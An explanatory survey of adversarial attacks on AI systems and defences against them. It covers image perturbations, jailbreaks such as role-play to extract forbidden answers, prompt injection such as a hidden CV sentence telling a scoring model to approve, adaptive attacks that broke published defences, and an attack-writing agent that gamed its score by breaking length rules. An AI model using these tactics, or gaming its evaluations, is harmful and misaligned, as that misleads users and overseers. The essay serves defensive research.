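# Can AI systems be defended against adversarial attacks, and what role should technical experts play in policy?

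## What is an adversarial attack, and what would count as a defence?

An adversarial attack is an input designed to make an AI system behave in a way its builder or user does not want. The input may be a photograph, a sound recording, a computer file or a passage of text. The system receives it through the ordinary channel and processes it like any other input, but produces the wrong output. The attacker does not steal a password or change any code.

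The problem is older than the current wave of AI. In 2004 two groups showed that crafted messages could fool the simple statistical spam filters of the time. In 2013 two other groups independently found an effective way to fool neural networks, the layered statistical models behind most present-day AI, and research grew quickly. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues recount this history in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), the taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

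### Three kinds of attack

An adversarial example is an input, typically an image, altered so that a model misreads it, but so slightly that a person still reads it correctly. In a well-known demonstration from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) changed a photograph's pixel values by about the smallest step that an ordinary image file can record. GoogLeNet, an image-recognition network, then gave the picture a different label, although the change was invisible to people. This narrow sense of the term is the more common one, but Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, apply the term to any input that an attacker designs to cause a mistake, however different it looks from an ordinary one.

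A jailbreak is a user's input that gets a model to do something its developer forbids. The usual targets are language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Suppose a school runs a tutoring chatbot that is set up to give hints but never finished answers. A pupil asks for the answer to question 4, and the chatbot refuses. The pupil then asks it to play a retired teacher reading aloud from an old answer key, and it gives the answer. Role-play like this is one of the standard techniques in the NIST taxonomy. In serious cases, the user is seeking more harmful output.

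Prompt injection is text that a third party plants in material a model reads, and that the model then follows as an instruction. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a recruiter who uses a language model to score CVs. One candidate hides a sentence in their CV telling the model to approve it for interview, and the model does so. David C says this works because language models predict the next fragment of text from all the text so far, and nothing inside them separates the recruiter's instructions from the candidate's data.

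Jailbreaks and prompt injections often use similar tricks, but the attacker in a jailbreak is the chatbot's user. In a prompt injection, the user is often the victim, and the attacker may never use the system.

Adversarial attacks are different from data poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with training data to corrupt what a model learns, and from model theft, in which someone copies a model without permission.

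### What the attacker wants, knows and may change

Calling a system "robust" means very little unless the attack is named. A threat model states what the attacker wants, knows and is allowed to change. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, treat it as part of the defence, because without one no experiment could prove claims about the defence wrong. The threat model also limits which attacks count as breaking the defence. If a defence is claimed to withstand changes up to a certain size, an attack with larger changes may show that the claim is of little use, but it has not broken the defence.

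Some attackers are satisfied with any error, while others need a particular one. A virus writer, for example, wants the scanner to pass a malicious program as harmless, and has no use for making it flag a harmless program as malicious. Published success rates depend heavily on which goal is chosen. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI that acts in the physical world, warns against comparing these rates across threat models, because making a machine fail at its task is a different risk from steering it along a path the attacker chooses.

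An attacker's knowledge of a model can range from white-box access, which means full knowledge of its internals, to black-box access, which means only being able to send inputs and see outputs. Many real attackers fall somewhere in between. Black-box access can be enough for a successful attack. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries to fool a classifier. An attacker can also build a substitute model, find inputs that fool it, and use them against the real target.

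Researchers still usually test defences against white-box attackers. They follow Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from nineteenth-century cryptography that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows how it works. The defender may keep a small secret, such as a key. Carlini and colleagues add that the defender must be able to replace the secret easily if it leaks, and that an attacker must not be able to work it out by querying the system. A defence that holds against a white-box attacker also holds against a black-box one, but not necessarily the reverse.

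The changes an attacker may make are the hardest part to define. For images, researchers normally set a perturbation budget, which is the largest change to an input that the threat model allows. Of the several ways to measure a change, two are the most common.

- L-infinity is the largest change to any single value. A budget of 8/255 lets the attacker shift every pixel value at once, each by up to 8 of the 255 steps between darkest and brightest.
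- L2 is ordinary straight-line distance. One squares every change, adds up the squares and takes the square root.

The two budgets permit different attacks. If an attacker shifts each of an image's 1,000 values by 0.03, the change measures 0.03 in L-infinity and about 0.95 in L2 (0.03 times the square root of 1,000). With an L2 budget of 0.95, the attacker could instead change one pixel from nearly black to nearly white and leave the other 999 alone. An L-infinity budget of 0.03 rules that out.

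Neither measure describes real attackers very well. Gilmer and colleagues describe a pirate who streams a pay-per-view boxing match and has to get past software that recognises copyrighted video. The pirate can alter the video visibly as long as the content survives, because viewers will put up with a cropped picture, or footage of a television screen, if they can follow the fight. In other cases the input only has to look unsuspicious, or is not constrained at all.

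Carlini and colleagues concede that limiting attackers to small changes to an input is a poor match for real threats. They defend the limit because it makes robustness measurable, and because a model that fails against tiny changes will almost certainly fail against an attacker with more freedom. Resisting small changes is therefore a reasonable first test of a defence, but not a sufficient one.

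Attackers don't face even this hurdle with language models. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) explains why. Someone attacking an image classifier has to stay close to the original picture, because replacing a cat with a dog also changes the right answer. But a forbidden answer from a chatbot is forbidden whatever the user typed. Researchers therefore let the attacker type anything, which leaves the defender with no limited set of inputs to defend against.

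### Why many tiny changes add up

An invisible change to an input can fool a classifier that has no unusual bug. Goodfellow and colleagues showed that this happens even with linear classifiers, which are among the simplest. A linear classifier multiplies each input value by a fixed weight, adds up the products and decides based on whether the total is above or below zero.

Suppose a linear classifier takes 1,000 input values, each with a weight of either +0.05 or −0.05, and answers "yes" when the score is above zero. One input scores +1, so the answer is "yes". An attacker may change each value by at most 0.03. If the attacker knows the weights, the most effective attack is to lower every value with a positive weight and raise every value with a negative one. Each change takes only 0.05 × 0.03 = 0.0015 off the score, but 1,000 of them take off 1.5. The score falls to −0.5, and the answer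 changes to "no".

Random changes of the same size would barely move the score. About half would raise it and half would lower it, so they would mostly cancel, and the total shift would typically be about 0.05, a twentieth of the margin. A classifier can therefore pass a huge number of tests with random noise and still fail against one deliberate change that is no larger.

The worst-case shift is the budget times the average weight times the number of inputs, so the number of inputs matters as much as the size of the change. With 100 inputs instead of 1,000, the shift would be 0.15 and the attack would fail. Images have many thousands of input values, and the L-infinity budget applies to each separately, so the attacker's total influence grows with the size of the image while each change stays invisible.

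For a linear classifier, one can also calculate exactly how much change is safe. Under L-infinity, the limit is the margin divided by the sum of the absolute values of the weights, according to Zhao (2026) in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning. Here that is 1 ÷ 50 = 0.02. No change below 0.02 per input can flip the answer, but an attacker allowed changes of up to 0.03 per input can flip it.

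Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks, though not linear, come close, because designers favour near-linear components that are easy to train. If so, a crude linear attack should work on them too. The team calculated which direction of change in each pixel would increase the network's error, and moved every pixel by the same amount in that direction. When they shifted the pixels in images of handwritten digits by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, one type of network misread 89.4% of the altered digits. Training on random noise of that size hardly helped. Networks trained on noisy digits still misread 86.2% or 90.4% of the attacked ones, depending on the kind of noise, as one would expect if the effects of random changes tend to cancel out while those of the attack add up. Near-linearity may not fully explain why such attacks work. Vassilev and colleagues mention another possible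 explanation, that models rely on features of an image that do not match human perception.

### Three standards for a feasible defence

Much of the disagreement about whether defence is feasible comes from people holding defences to different standards. There are at least three: guaranteeing that attacks fail, making them harder to carry out, and containing the damage when they succeed.

A defence meets the guarantee standard if no attack in a stated class can succeed against it. For classifiers, the usual guarantee is a certificate, which Zhao defines as a proof that the answer stays the same for every change within the budget. The linear classifier with 1,000 inputs has a certificate for any change below 0.02 per input. A proof covers every attack within that class, including those nobody has invented yet and adaptive attacks, which an attacker designs with knowledge of the defence. Testing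 shows only that the attacks somebody tried did not work. However, a guarantee does not cover attacks outside the stated class. Guarantees are also rare. According to Vassilev and colleagues, developers adopt many protections without proof because they appear to work in practice.

The cost standard is less demanding, requiring only that a defence make attacks expensive enough to deter most attackers. The reasoning, given in *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023), is that attackers attack only when the benefits exceed the costs. House locks and much of computer security work on this principle. A threat model can also include the cost, as *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) does by counting computing effort among the attacker's capabilities.

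Some security researchers distrust this standard. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), which broke seven published defences, argues that a defence which lengthens an attack from one second to ten has not increased robustness. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about prompt injection, said on his blog in October 2025 that "99% is a failing grade" in application security, because a motivated attacker will find the remaining 1%. Rando and colleagues discuss the opposing view, that layers of safeguards which make failure improbable may be sufficient. They grant that such layers have protected users from harmful content, but reply that more complex and opaque systems are harder for researchers to test rigorously, so nobody may know how secure they are.

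The cost standard is weakest where attacks are easy to repeat or attackers stand to gain a lot. Needing ten seconds of computer time would deter nobody, and even needing months of skilled work probably wouldn't deter a government, though it would deter most people. Some jailbreaks also work on many requests and carry over to other models, so after one person spends months finding one, the next attacker may need no effort at all. It is hard to assess whether a defence meets the cost standard without knowing which attackers it is meant to deter and what they stand to gain.

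Containment assumes that some attacks will get through, and a system meets this standard if a successful attack does little harm. OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection*, from March 2026, adopts this standard for agents, meaning models that take actions on a user's behalf, and calls for limits on the impact of manipulation "even if some attacks succeed". OpenAI's *Hardening Atlas against prompt injection*, published three months earlier, shows why agents that operate a web browser need such limits. Such an agent can do much of what its user can, so a successful injection could in principle make it forward private email, send money or delete files. David C passes on a design rule that while a model is processing material from some party, it should have no more privileges than that party has.

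In the recruiter's case, containment depends on what the model's score decides. If the score only sets the order in which a person reads all the CVs, the hidden sentence moves its author up the pile. If the model uses the score to book interviews and reject everyone else, the same sentence gets its author an interview. But containment can make an agent less useful, since much of what an agent can do depends on its permissions. It is also harder to apply to jailbreaks, where the harm may lie in the text itself. A developer can remove dangerous material from the training data so that a jailbroken model has less to reveal, but Vassilev and colleagues caution that this may make the model worse at generalising and at detecting harmful content.

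A defence can pass one of these standards and fail another. If the video-matching software came with a certificate that no change of up to 8/255 per pixel would make it miss a copyrighted frame, it would pass the guarantee standard for that class of changes. But if a pirate could still evade it by spending a minute cropping the picture, it would fail the standard based on how much effort an attack takes.

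By contrast, a filter that blocks known injection phrases may stop lazy attempts, so the least determined attackers would have to work harder. It guarantees nothing, because, as David C points out, there are endless ways to reword an attack. If the agent behind the filter can move money, a single successful attack may be very expensive.

Suppose an email assistant can summarise messages for its owner but cannot send, delete or open anything. Anyone who can write an email may be able to fool it, for free and as often as they like, but the only result is a misleading summary. Most people could tolerate that, so the assistant meets the containment standard, though it fails the other two outright. If its owner approves payments based on those summaries, it might fail on containment too.

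## Why have so many published defences failed?

Many published defences stopped nearly every attack in their designers' tests but failed when another team attacked them, usually because the designers had tested them against weak attacks.

Testing can show that a defence is broken, but not that it is sound. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* points out that an attacker needs only one way through, while a defender has to show that there is none. Suppose a classifier still labels 60% of its test images correctly under some attack. This shows only that its robust accuracy against the best possible attack is at most 60%. A better attack may lower the figure to 40% or to zero.

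A convincing test therefore needs an adaptive attack. Designing one takes skill and time, and the people who built the defence have to try hard to break something they want to work.

### How a defence can hide its weak points

The standard attack on image classifiers is projected gradient descent (PGD). It works like the one-step attack by Goodfellow and colleagues, but takes many small steps, often hundreds. Before each step it recalculates the gradient, which measures how the network's error changes with each pixel. If a step takes the image outside the perturbation budget, PGD moves it back to the edge.

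A gradient-based attack makes small changes to an image, using the gradient to choose changes that increase the network's error. Gradient masking makes the gradient close to zero or erratic, so the attack stalls. The tester concludes that the defence works, although the images that fool the network still exist.

This can happen by accident. A classifier typically gives each possible label a score, converts the scores into probabilities and picks the highest. If there are two labels and the correct one leads by 2 points, its probability is about 88%. The slope that PGD usually follows is proportional to the remaining 12%. Multiplying all the scores by 10 doesn't change which label scores highest for any image, so the classifier makes the same decisions and the same altered images fool it. But the lead is now 20 points and the probability is about 99.9999998%, which ordinary 32-bit arithmetic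 rounds to 1, leaving no remainder. The computed slope is therefore zero for every pixel, and PGD never moves from its starting point.

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) describes a real model with this problem. The model classified 81% of unaltered images correctly, and 80% under an attack that followed the usual slope, but other attacks reduced its accuracy to 40%. Dividing the model's scores by a constant made PGD far more effective.

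*Obfuscated Gradients* describes several other ways a defence can deprive an attacker of a usable slope, and how the attacker can recover one. Some defences include an operation that has no usable slope, which the attacker can replace with a smooth approximation when calculating the slope. For example, if a filter cleans up an image but returns nearly the same picture, the attacker can often calculate the slope as if the filter did nothing. Other defences add randomness, so the attacker averages the slope over many runs. A third group passes the image through so many rounds of computation that the slope shrinks to almost nothing or becomes extremely large, and the attacker has to restate the problem in a form that avoids this.

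One sign of gradient masking is that a black-box attack works better than a white-box one. Another is a success rate below 100% when the attacker may change the image without limit. Such an attacker should always succeed, so a lower rate points to a faulty attack. But the absence of these signs doesn't prove that a defence works. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, object that researchers had started to treat a list of five such signs as a sufficient test, although some masked models show none of them.

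### The record from 2017 to 2020

By 2017 many researchers had given up on classifying adversarial examples correctly and were trying to detect them instead. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) broke ten detection methods. Two of these trained a neural network to recognise attacked images, and on handwritten digits they caught at least 98% of attacks by someone who didn't know about the detector. When Carlini and Wagner designed their attack to fool the detector too, it succeeded every time and altered the digits only about 10% more than an attack on an undefended classifier.

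A year later, *Obfuscated Gradients* examined nine defences, all from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on masked gradients, and the team broke six of those completely and one partly. The nine also included adversarial training, which trains a model on attacked inputs. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) still lists it as standing up to adaptive attacks, with significant limitations.

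Researchers responded to these failures by trying adaptive attacks on their own defences. According to *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020), designers did this for almost no new defences in 2017, a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues still broke thirteen recent defences, using no new techniques and consistently simpler attacks than the designers had tried. Many designers had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without changing it to suit the new one. In all but one case the designers accepted that the attacks worked, and the remaining team did not reply.

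This is the most worrying part of the early record, because these designers had followed the advice to attack their own defences adaptively, and most of them still did it badly.

### AutoAttack, a minimum test for image models

Croce and Hein responded by removing as much of the designer's judgement as possible. Their test, AutoAttack, combines four attacks with fixed settings. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. One of these follows a ratio of score differences, which stays the same if all the scores are multiplied by 10, so the accident described above cannot stop it. A third attack looks for the smallest change that alters the answer. The fourth, Square Attack, tries random changes and keeps those that help, without using slopes. An image counts as broken if any of the four succeeds.

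Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 models from recent papers. It gave a lower robust accuracy than the designers had reported for all but one model, where the difference was 0.03 percentage points. The drop was more than 10 points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. For one model with a reported robust accuracy of 31.4%, one of AutoAttack's two PGD attacks left accuracy at 89.48% and the other cut it to zero.

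A defence called k-Winners-Take-All shows why it matters to test with a variety of attacks. The defence keeps only the strongest signals in each layer of the network and sets the rest to zero, so tiny changes to an image cause abrupt changes in the internal signals. Tramèr and colleagues describe it as intentionally designed to mask gradients. Its designers reported a robust accuracy of 52.4%. The smallest-change attack failed on every image, but Square Attack reduced accuracy to 20.44%, and all four attacks together reduced it to 18.50%.

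AutoAttack became the standard test on *RobustBench* (2020), a public leaderboard that has covered more than 120 models. Designers may be tempted to tailor their defences to a fixed test, so the organisers also ask outsiders to submit adaptive attacks. Croce and Hein themselves call AutoAttack a minimal test.

*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) also criticises the benchmark, reporting that even simple detectors catch AutoAttack's images almost perfectly and that its attacks become less effective at higher image resolutions. The resolution problem limits what the leaderboard can show about large photographs. The detection result is less persuasive because AutoAttack does not try to evade detectors, and several of the detectors broken in 2017 also did well until someone tried to evade them.

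### "The Attacker Moves Second"

Language models made testing harder again. Text changes in whole words or fragments of words, so an attacker can't refine it in tiny steps along a gradient. The best-known method that tries to use gradients anyway takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, about 256,000 in total, to find a 20-fragment ending for a prompt. Many designers fell back on testing against fixed lists of old jailbreaks and injections, or ran off-the-shelf attacks without adapting them to the defence.

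In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues judged this worse than testing practice for image models a decade earlier. The 14 researchers, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, released the study in October 2025, and it appeared at USENIX Security 2026, a computer-security conference. They attacked twelve defences of four types.

- **Prompting.** Spotlighting marks which text the model should trust, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, and RPO adds wording optimised to prevent jailbreaks.
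- **Training.** Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign train the model on examples of attacks.
- **Filtering.** Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor use a separate detector to flag suspicious text.
- **Secret knowledge.** Data Sentinel and MELON run a hidden check that the attacker supposedly doesn't know about.

The team used four kinds of attacker. The first used approximate gradients, and the second was a language model trained by reinforcement learning to write attacks. The third used a language model to rewrite its most promising attempts repeatedly, keeping the best. The fourth was a crowd of more than 500 people in an online competition with $20,000 in prizes. For each defence, the team chose the attackers most likely to succeed.

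Nasr and colleagues ran seven of the defences with the same model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, on the same tasks, so the results can be compared directly. The tasks came from AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants injections in the emails, files and web pages an agent reads. The table gives the share of test cases in which the attack succeeded.

| Defence | Fixed attack | Adaptive search | Ordinary tasks completed |
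|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 73% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 72% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 39% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 58% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 39% |

MELON and PIGuard appeared to stop the fixed attack completely, and PIGuard was the most resistant to the adaptive one. But with PIGuard installed, the agent completed barely half as many ordinary tasks. The search could use up to 800 queries per case, but its successful attacks on these defences typically needed only 14 to 46.

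The other five defences did no better. The MetaSecAlign paper had reported a 2% attack success rate on AgentDojo, but the adaptive search reached 96%. Attacks succeeded in 96% to 98% of cases against RPO, and in every case against Circuit Breakers and StruQ. The Data Sentinel paper had reported that the defence missed almost no attacks, but the team got past it every time.

MELON's failure shows how attackers can adapt to a defence. MELON runs the agent twice, the second time with a harmless request to summarise the material. If the agent takes the same action in both runs, the instruction probably came from the material rather than the user, and MELON raises an alarm. On one model, an attacker using a search succeeded 76% of the time without knowing this design. Once the attacker knew the design, the search quickly found injections that told the model to act normally if it was only summarising,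 and success rose to 95%.

People did better still. On 29 combinations of task, model and defence that both the crowd and the automated search attempted, at least one person succeeded on each, while the search succeeded on 69%. The comparison somewhat favours the crowd, since up to several hundred people tried each combination and the search had only one run at it. Three people attempted all 29. The best of them succeeded on 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

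Nasr and colleagues also caution that most of their results are not comparable across defences, because they followed each defence's original test set-up where they could. They gave the attackers plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether the defences could be broken, not how much effort it would take. They left out systems that fix their plan of action before reading untrusted text, since that design would have made the attacks fail in most of the chosen tasks. They say filters are still useful for stopping unsophisticated attackers.

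The study therefore provides more evidence about whether defences can guarantee security than about how much effort attacks take, though its competition data suggest that some defences do make attacks harder. Against one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, 11.1% of people's submissions succeeded with no defence and 0.4% with MELON. At those rates, an attacker would need hundreds of attempts instead of about ten. Spotlighting gave no such benefit, and for several models a larger share of submissions succeeded with it than without it.

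Other teams have found the same pattern. In *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) had already bypassed eight defences, with attack success rates above 50%. *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026) reports that a guard that blocks a fixed jailbreak attack almost every time fails in about one in three cases once the attacker adapts.

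### What attackers learn over several rounds

An attacker who fails can read the model's reply and try something else. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026), a benchmark presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, measured how much this helps. It has 21 scenarios, each of which gives a model a task and a rule to follow. In one, the model handles a decision on an academic paper, and the attacker tries to insert a forged reviewer's score into the author's reply. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro took turns as attacker and defender in 945 contests.

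On the first attempt, attackers succeeded 0% of the time against Opus and GPT-5.4 and 1% against Gemini. Within 15 attempts, the success rates were 7.9% against Opus, 9.5% against GPT-5.4 and 16.8% against Gemini, and they were still rising when the contests stopped. (The abstract on the conference's page gives a slightly higher range of 8.3% to 19.0%.) Someone who tested only the first attempt would have concluded that all three models were close to secure.

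Extra attempts alone don't explain the rise. In a separate experiment on three scenarios, attackers who could see their earlier attempts and the replies won 13 of 36 contests, while attackers with the same number of attempts but no memory won none.

Jain and colleagues also replayed successful attacks word for word. The attacks worked again 67% of the time against the model they were written for, but only 12% against the others. This helps explain why old attack lists make new defences look good, since most of the listed attacks were written for other targets.

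The benchmark is limited because its models produced text without operating real tools, and it ran most pairings of models only five times per scenario. The attacking models also refuse to write some attacks, so a skilled human attacker might well do better.

### AI systems that do the testing

In 2020 Tramèr and colleagues wrote that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated". AI agents that write and run code have since weakened that claim.

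*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could write working attacks on 75 defences for image classifiers. Of these, 51 used real research code and 24 were tidy versions written as teaching exercises. An attack succeeded if it cut accuracy to less than half its normal level. In the first version of the study, in March 2025, one agent broke 75% of the exercises, but the best result on real code was 11 of 51 (21%). The attacks cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence.

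The agents followed the same sequence of steps as a human expert, so their progress shows where they got stuck. The best agent got 31 of the 51 real defences to run in a suitable form and obtained gradients for 22. A single-step attack worked on 13, and a full PGD attack on 11. When a defence had masked gradients, the agent never found the remedy. Old software was also an obstacle, as no model broke any of the 16 defences written in an early version of one programming library.

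By the final version in July, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) could break 37% of the real defences and 87% of the exercises with a combination of agents. Those agents ran on 2025 models, so the percentages are best read as a lower bound on what newer models could break.

*Claudini* (March 2026) went further by having agents invent attack methods. An agent such as Claude Code received more than 30 published attack algorithms, their results and a scoring program with a fixed computing budget. It proposed a new algorithm, ran it and studied the score, repeating this cycle about 100 times.

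One target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an OpenAI model that screens messages for harmful content. On 40 test queries about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the best published algorithm got past it 48% of the time and the best new one 80%. The other target was Meta-SecAlign-70B, a version of the MetaSecAlign model that Nasr's team had attacked. The new algorithms forced it to output a chosen word in every test, while the best older algorithm succeeded in 82% of tests after extensive tuning. The agents had developed the new algorithms on three unrelated models, to make a model produce random text.

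The agents mostly combined and tuned existing ideas, and did much worse without the library of earlier attacks. At one point an agent ran out of real improvements and began to game the score, for instance by making its attack text longer than the rules allowed. The attacks also need white-box access, so they don't work directly on a model that its developer keeps private. Even so, *Claudini* proposes this kind of automated attack as the minimum test for any new defence. That seems reasonable, since a defence that can be broken by recombining old ideas probably wouldn't stop a competent person either.

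Attackers don't always need white-box access. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) used a language model to improve injections. The attacker learned only whether each attempt had succeeded and did not know which defence it faced. The researchers tested ten defences. On one model, PIGuard stopped every fixed attack but let through 28% of the adapted ones. Some defences that restrict what an agent can do held up much better, and Progent held up almost completely.

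### Do cheap attacks help defenders too?

Attacks that are quick and easy to run help defenders most before release. A designer can now run a test in days that once needed a specialist, and drop a bad idea before anyone depends on it. Developers of private models have a further advantage because only they can run white-box attacks on their systems. Anyone can download an open-weight model, so attackers can run the same tests on it.

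Automated tests can also show which repairs work. Jain and colleagues added one paragraph telling models to trust their original instructions over later additions that contradicted them. Across six scenarios, the attackers' success rate fell from 41% to 26%. Their wins fell from 13 in 45 to none in the scenario with the forged reviewer's score, but stayed at 18 in 45 in one about protecting a password, a problem that a developer who saw only the average would miss. In another experiment, letting the defender remember earlier attempts cut the attackers' success rate from 57% to 31%.

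It is less clear that defenders can keep up by patching. *CAITLYN* (2026) describes agents that write new defensive rules whenever attacks get through. An attacker who could read the rules rewrote 113 previously blocked attacks, and 38 of them got through. The system then used those 38 to write better rules and quickly closed the gaps. But success against attacks the system has already seen is the same kind of evidence that misled earlier designers. A harder test is whether the improved rules also block new rewrites over repeated rounds.

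Designers could build for this test too. Nasr and colleagues warn against treating their automated attacks as a target, because surviving them is necessary for robustness but not sufficient. *AttriGuard* (2026) tested its own prompt-injection defence with a version of Nasr's search, and attacks succeeded much less often than against rival defences. Raising the limit from 200 to 500 attempts per case made no difference against AttriGuard but noticeably helped attacks on the rivals. This is much better evidence than a score on a fixed list of attacks. But the designers ran the test themselves, as had the designers of most of the thirteen defences broken in 2020, and human attackers have succeeded where this kind of search failed.

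Many designers still don't use the testing tools they have. In November 2026, nine years after Carlini and Wagner broke the ten detectors, *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* found that adaptive testing of defences for web-browsing agents "remains limited in scope".

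## How much protection does adversarial training give?

Adversarial training is the main defence for image classifiers that has remained effective against adaptive attacks. On the most widely used benchmark, it raises accuracy under attack from zero to about 74%. It protects against the kind and size of image change used in training, but the protection weakens quickly outside those limits. Adversarial training also makes models less accurate on ordinary images and takes much more computing power than standard training.

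### How the training works

In ordinary training, a network receives a labelled image, the training program measures the network's error with a number called the loss, and it then adjusts the network's weights to lower the loss. Adversarial training adds an attack before the adjustment. The program first alters the image to make the loss as high as the perturbation budget allows, and then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered image. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, give the standard objective, which in words is:

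minimise over θ the average of [ the maximum over δ of L(f(x + δ; θ), y) ]

Here x is an image, y its correct label, f the network, θ its weights and L the loss. The change to the image is δ, which must stay within the budget. The attacker chooses δ to maximize the loss, and the defender chooses θ to minimize that maximum, so researchers call this a min-max objective.

Finding the true maximum is impractical for a large network, so designers approximate it with PGD, the same many-step attack that testers use. Suppose the budget is 8/255. PGD starts from a small random change to the image. For every pixel value, it computes whether raising or lowering the value would increase the loss, then moves it by 2/255 in that direction. If a value is already 7/255 above the original, another step up would make it 9/255 above, so PGD cuts it back to 8/255. After ten steps, the program updates the weights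 once, using the attacked image. It then attacks the next images from scratch, because the weights have changed and the old attacks may no longer work.

The ten attack steps account for most of the computation, since each requires a forward and a backward pass through the network. Each takes somewhat less computation than an ordinary training step, because PGD needs slopes only for the pixels, not the weights. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that a round of training with ten attack steps takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary round. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) identifies this computation as the reason the method is difficult to apply to larger models and datasets.

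Training only on attacked images tends to reduce clean accuracy. A popular variant from 2019, called TRADES, lets the designer control the balance with a loss made of two parts:

loss = error on the original image + β × difference between the predictions for the original and attacked images

Suppose a network gives "cat" a probability of 90% for the original image and 60% for the attacked one. Both answers are correct, but the second part of the loss still penalises the drop. A larger β increases that penalty, which usually improves robust accuracy and lowers clean accuracy.

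Lowering clean accuracy does not always improve robustness. Wu, Song and colleagues tested five values of β on the same network in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, a 2025 conference paper. Raising β from 2 to 6 lowered clean accuracy from 95.21% to 93.07%. Robust accuracy was highest at β = 3, at 71.31%, and fell to 70.69% at β = 6, so raising β above 3 reduced clean accuracy without improving robustness.

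### How robust the best models are

Most of the evidence comes from CIFAR-10, a collection of colour photographs only 32 pixels wide, in ten categories such as cats, ships and trucks. Its test set has 10,000 images, and the usual L-infinity budget is 8/255. The table shows some results from the RobustBench leaderboard.

| Training method | Year | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
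| Ordinary training | – | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| Original PGD training | 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| TRADES | 2019 | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| With 50 million synthetic images | 2023 | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| With 300 million synthetic images | 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |

Much of the progress since 2019 has come from larger networks and from synthetic training images made by generative models. When Wu and colleagues trained a network on the original CIFAR-10 images alone, it reached 56.85% robust accuracy against a 40-step PGD attack. When they trained the same design on a mixture that was 90% synthetic, it reached 73.77%, and its clean accuracy rose from 77.16% to 94.40%.

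RobustBench ranks the model in the last row of the table, by Bartoldson and colleagues, first. However, *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), a comparison of robust and ordinary models, names a modified version of this network as the most robust. The modified version adds a filter called MeanSparse, which removes small variations in the network's internal signals. It has 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy on AutoAttack, the standard set of four attacks. Under an attack tailored to the filter, its robust accuracy is 73.10%, slightly below that of the same network without the filter.

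The same thing happened with two other networks. Adding MeanSparse to one raised its AutoAttack score on CIFAR-10 from 71.07% to 72.08%, but a tailored attack reduced it to 68.94%. On CIFAR-100, a harder collection with 100 categories, the filter raised another network's score from 42.67% to 44.78%, but a tailored attack reduced it to 42.25%, as the RobustBench listing shows. In all three cases, the filter seems to have made the network harder for AutoAttack to test without making it more robust.

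The best newer result is from Wu and colleagues, who used a vision transformer, a type of network that processes an image as a sequence of small squares. Their model reached 95.76% clean and 74.97% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, and 82.45% and 44.07% on CIFAR-100. RobustBench does not list the model, and the robust figures come from AutoAttack alone. But the model has no added filter like the one that made AutoAttack overestimate robustness in the MeanSparse cases, so there is less reason to doubt these figures.

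ImageNet is closer to practical use than CIFAR-10 because it contains full-size photographs in 1,000 categories. Researchers normally halve the perturbation budget to 4/255 for ImageNet, so the results for the two datasets are not directly comparable. The best ImageNet model in Bunzel's comparison has 78.80% clean and 62.12% robust accuracy. It also uses MeanSparse, but a similar network without the filter does about as well. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested the network without the filter on 1,000 images and found 79.7% clean and 62.3% robust accuracy. A much smaller network in the same test had only 42.2% robust accuracy.

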